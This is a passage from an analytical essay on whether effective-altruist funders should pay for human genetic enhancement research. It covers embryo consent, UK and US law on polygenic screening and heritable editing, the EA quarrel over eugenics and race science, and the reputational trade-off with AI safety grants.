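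An embryo can't consent to being selected or edited. Defenders of enhancement reply that parents already make irreversible choices for their children, and that ordinary conception carries genetic risks too. They can add that selection doesn't make the chosen child worse off, because a different embryo would have become a different person. That argument doesn't apply to editing, which could injure a child who would otherwise have been healthy. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, notes that people have died in first human trials of other treatments even though earlier tests had shown no warning signs.

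Enhancing adults would avoid the problem of consent, but Benson-Tilsen considers the methods for doing so speculative and in some cases dangerous. The risk to the first children is the hardest objection for him to answer, because nobody can know whether a strong method is safe until children have been born through it.

### The law in Britain and America

In the United Kingdom, a clinic may test embryos only for a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. Polygenic screening, or PGT-P, doesn't meet that standard even for disease. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates clinics, confirmed in September 2025 that the practice was unlawful (*PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*). Baroness Merron, a health minister, repeated this in a written answer to Parliament, *Genetics* (Merron, 2025). A clinic that offered it could lose its licence and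 face criminal charges, according to the NHS's Genomics Education Programme.

British couples can get round the rule. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* describes patients who have American companies rank their embryos and then ask their clinic for a particular one. The embryologist Cristina Hickman doubts that a judge would make them accept a different embryo. The Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that the present law is bad for safety, because patients can lawfully obtain the scores but their clinicians are not allowed to help them understand the results. The HFEA (2026) has not changed its position. Papers for its scientific committee in June record the view that the scores describe populations better than individuals.

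The United States is permissive about embryo screening, and no federal law stops a clinic from ranking embryos by predicted IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says doctors should use polygenic screening only in supervised research, but its position doesn't bind them.

American law is much stricter about heritable editing, which makes changes that pass to later generations. A company would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress forbids the agency to consider the application. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a clause in the appropriations text for fiscal year 2027 bars the FDA from spending money to receive such an application and prevents any application from taking effect. Congress has to renew the clause with each budget, so the FDA could consider applications if one budget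 left it out.

Seventy countries prohibit heritable editing by law, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). South Africa comes closest to an exception, because its 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for heritable editing. But lawyers have disagreed over whether an older health statute forbids it, so a company could not safely rely on the guidelines.

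### Moratoria and the companies testing them

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. If scientists observed it for exactly ten years, it would end in 2035. In the fast case for reprogenetics, regulators allow the first use in 2036, so the moratorium would delay enhancement only slightly unless governments extended it.

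Several start-ups have gone ahead with the laboratory work. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as companies that reportedly considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that Origin is testing gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban.

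Tie rules out editing for intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks companies in this field aren't honest about their aims and are really in the business of improving babies. The legal change Tie wants would also remove an obstacle to enhancement, whatever she intends.

Screening already lets most couples avoid passing on a disease, so the medical case for editing is narrow. TecnoAndroid describes a Californian couple who wanted three or four children. After three rounds of IVF they had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three were free of the father's nerve disease. Editing might help them, though Greely thinks very few families are in that position.

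R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, fears that clinics will take patients to countries with weaker rules. A donor who helped a company do this would take a serious risk. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after his 2018 experiment. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute worries that another mistake would set back the whole field.

### Grants the law leaves open

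| Work a donor might fund | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic scores from adult volunteers' data | Lawful | Lawful |
| Ranking IVF embryos by predicted IQ | Lawful | Unlawful for clinics |
| Laboratory research on edited embryos | No federal money, and some states restrict it | Needs a licence, with a 14-day limit |
| Growing eggs from stem cells | Lawful | Lawful |
| A pregnancy from a lab-grown egg | Would need FDA permission | Barred |
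| A pregnancy from an edited embryo | Barred | Barred |

Most of what a $3 million budget could pay for is lawful in both countries. Since the 1990s, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. This makes private money more valuable in the United States, because a donor there is less likely to be paying for something the government would have funded anyway.

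Legal restrictions mainly affect the last steps, so a donor could pay for ten years of successful research and find that nobody may use the result. On Manifund, Benson-Tilsen lists worsening regulation as one way his project could fail. Methods that only select among natural variants may face fewer legal obstacles than editing, but the FDA has applied the congressional ban to mitochondrial replacement, which combines genetic material from two women's eggs without rewriting any DNA. It might treat an egg assembled from chosen chromosomes the same way.

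### The quarrel among effective altruists

A commenter called huw told Benson-Tilsen in *New cause area* that each new discussion of "any form of eugenics" damages effective altruism's work in poorer countries and its reputation in global health. The commenter argued that these discussions also drive away members of racial groups that eugenicists persecuted, even if nobody mentions differences between groups, and doubted that anyone in the community had the tact to discuss the subject without doing harm.

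Earlier disputes about race explain much of this reaction. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad has written a series on how prominent effective altruists, rationalists and writers close to them have treated "human biodiversity" as a legitimate subject. *Human Biodiversity* (Evan_Gaensbauer, 2024) calls the idea a modern form of race science. The fourth part of Thorstad's series, from October 2024, is about the blog Astral Codex Ten.

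Some first-hand evidence suggests that tolerance of race science has put people off. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* is by a person who was ashamed to be known as an effective altruist and had changed the subject when someone at a party guessed they were one. In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, a discussion of a forecasting conference, one commenter wanted no association with the event, while another defended a disputed speaker for his support of prediction markets. Because both complaints were about race science, they don't show that embryo selection alone would drive people away.

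In practice, the two subjects are hard to keep apart. In June 2025 the Berkeley Genomics Project held a summit for about 100 people at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that serves as a base for the rationalists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk. Several participants told Undark that a pseudonymous blogger who promotes race science was there. Benson-Tilsen said he could neither confirm nor deny it.

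He generally answers such worries by saying that people who avoid enhancement are probably "overly sensitive to low-context optics", meaning how it looks to someone who knows little about it. He puts public support at very roughly 45 per cent for using reprogenetics against disease and 30 per cent for using it to raise intelligence, and thinks opinion is open to change. He says reprogenetics has nothing to do with ancestry, since it would offer the same tools to any couple. He thinks effective altruists should say so publicly if they have decided against the subject.

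He took the point about exclusion more seriously than that answer suggests, and invited anyone who had been put off to talk to him. He also conceded that a newcomer might not be able to tell whether the movement's work on reprogenetics was eugenic, even if it wasn't, and that he hadn't thought much about this problem. This is a serious gap in his argument. An AI safety group has to win over legislators, journalists and recruits who may know its funder only from a headline, so even an unfair impression can do damage.

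### Could AI safety grantees lose support?

The possible damage depends on how much else the funder supports. If a funder spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, a $3 million enhancement grant that does as much good per dollar as that spending does net harm if it makes the spending more than 0.3 per cent less effective. For a funder who spends $29.4 million, the best guess for AI in SFF's 2025 round, the threshold is about 10 per cent. If enhancement did five times as much good per dollar as AI safety grants, the thresholds would be 1.5 and 51 per cent.

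Coefficient Giving could therefore reasonably refuse a grant that SFF accepts, even if the two agreed about timelines and ethics. SFF's evaluators can also publicly disown a controversial recommendation, as some did with Ovelle.

No public evidence shows that an AI safety organisation has lost money, staff or political support because its funder also paid for enhancement. Some critics made the connection years before SFF's enhancement round. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Hipster Eugenics* linked effective altruism and longtermism, the view that future people's welfare matters as much as present people's, to billionaires who want genetically superior children. Another grant might add little to existing suspicion, or it might give critics the proof they lacked. SFF's 2026 recommendations will offer a better test if any AI safety group then declines its money.

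### Is "AGI is too soon" sometimes a polite refusal?

Timing is an easy reason for a funder to give for turning down an application. The funder can cite it without accusing the applicant of eugenics, starting an argument about ethics, or admitting to a fear of bad publicity. A commenter on *Do better please* thought effective altruists neglected genetic enhancement for intelligence partly because of stigma. The commenter was not speaking for a funder, and no funder has publicly said that timing was a cover for another reason.

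Funders have said little. Benson-Tilsen reports that several told him AGI would come too soon. He wrote in his Manifund appeal that he had raised nothing and received "0 explanations". Kennedy expressed doubts about both timing and ethics but gave money anyway. The funders who reportedly cited timing could easily have been sincere, since half of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2033.

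An applicant could test whether timing is a funder's only objection by asking whether the funder would pay for the same project if AGI were certain to take 50 years. If it is, the funder should be willing to consider the project. The applicant could also ask whether the funder supports any uncontroversial project that takes 25 years to produce results. If it does, the delay alone can't explain the refusal, although the other project might be cheaper or more likely to succeed.

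A funder may also have both reasons. In the earlier example, a $3 million grant was worth about $22 million to the funder who saw a 40 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years, so only a reputational loss worth more than $19 million would justify refusing it. A funder with somewhat shorter timelines might value the same grant at $4 million, and a loss of just over $1 million would then justify refusal. That funder could truthfully say that AGI is coming too soon, even though it would have made the grant if the subject were uncontroversial.
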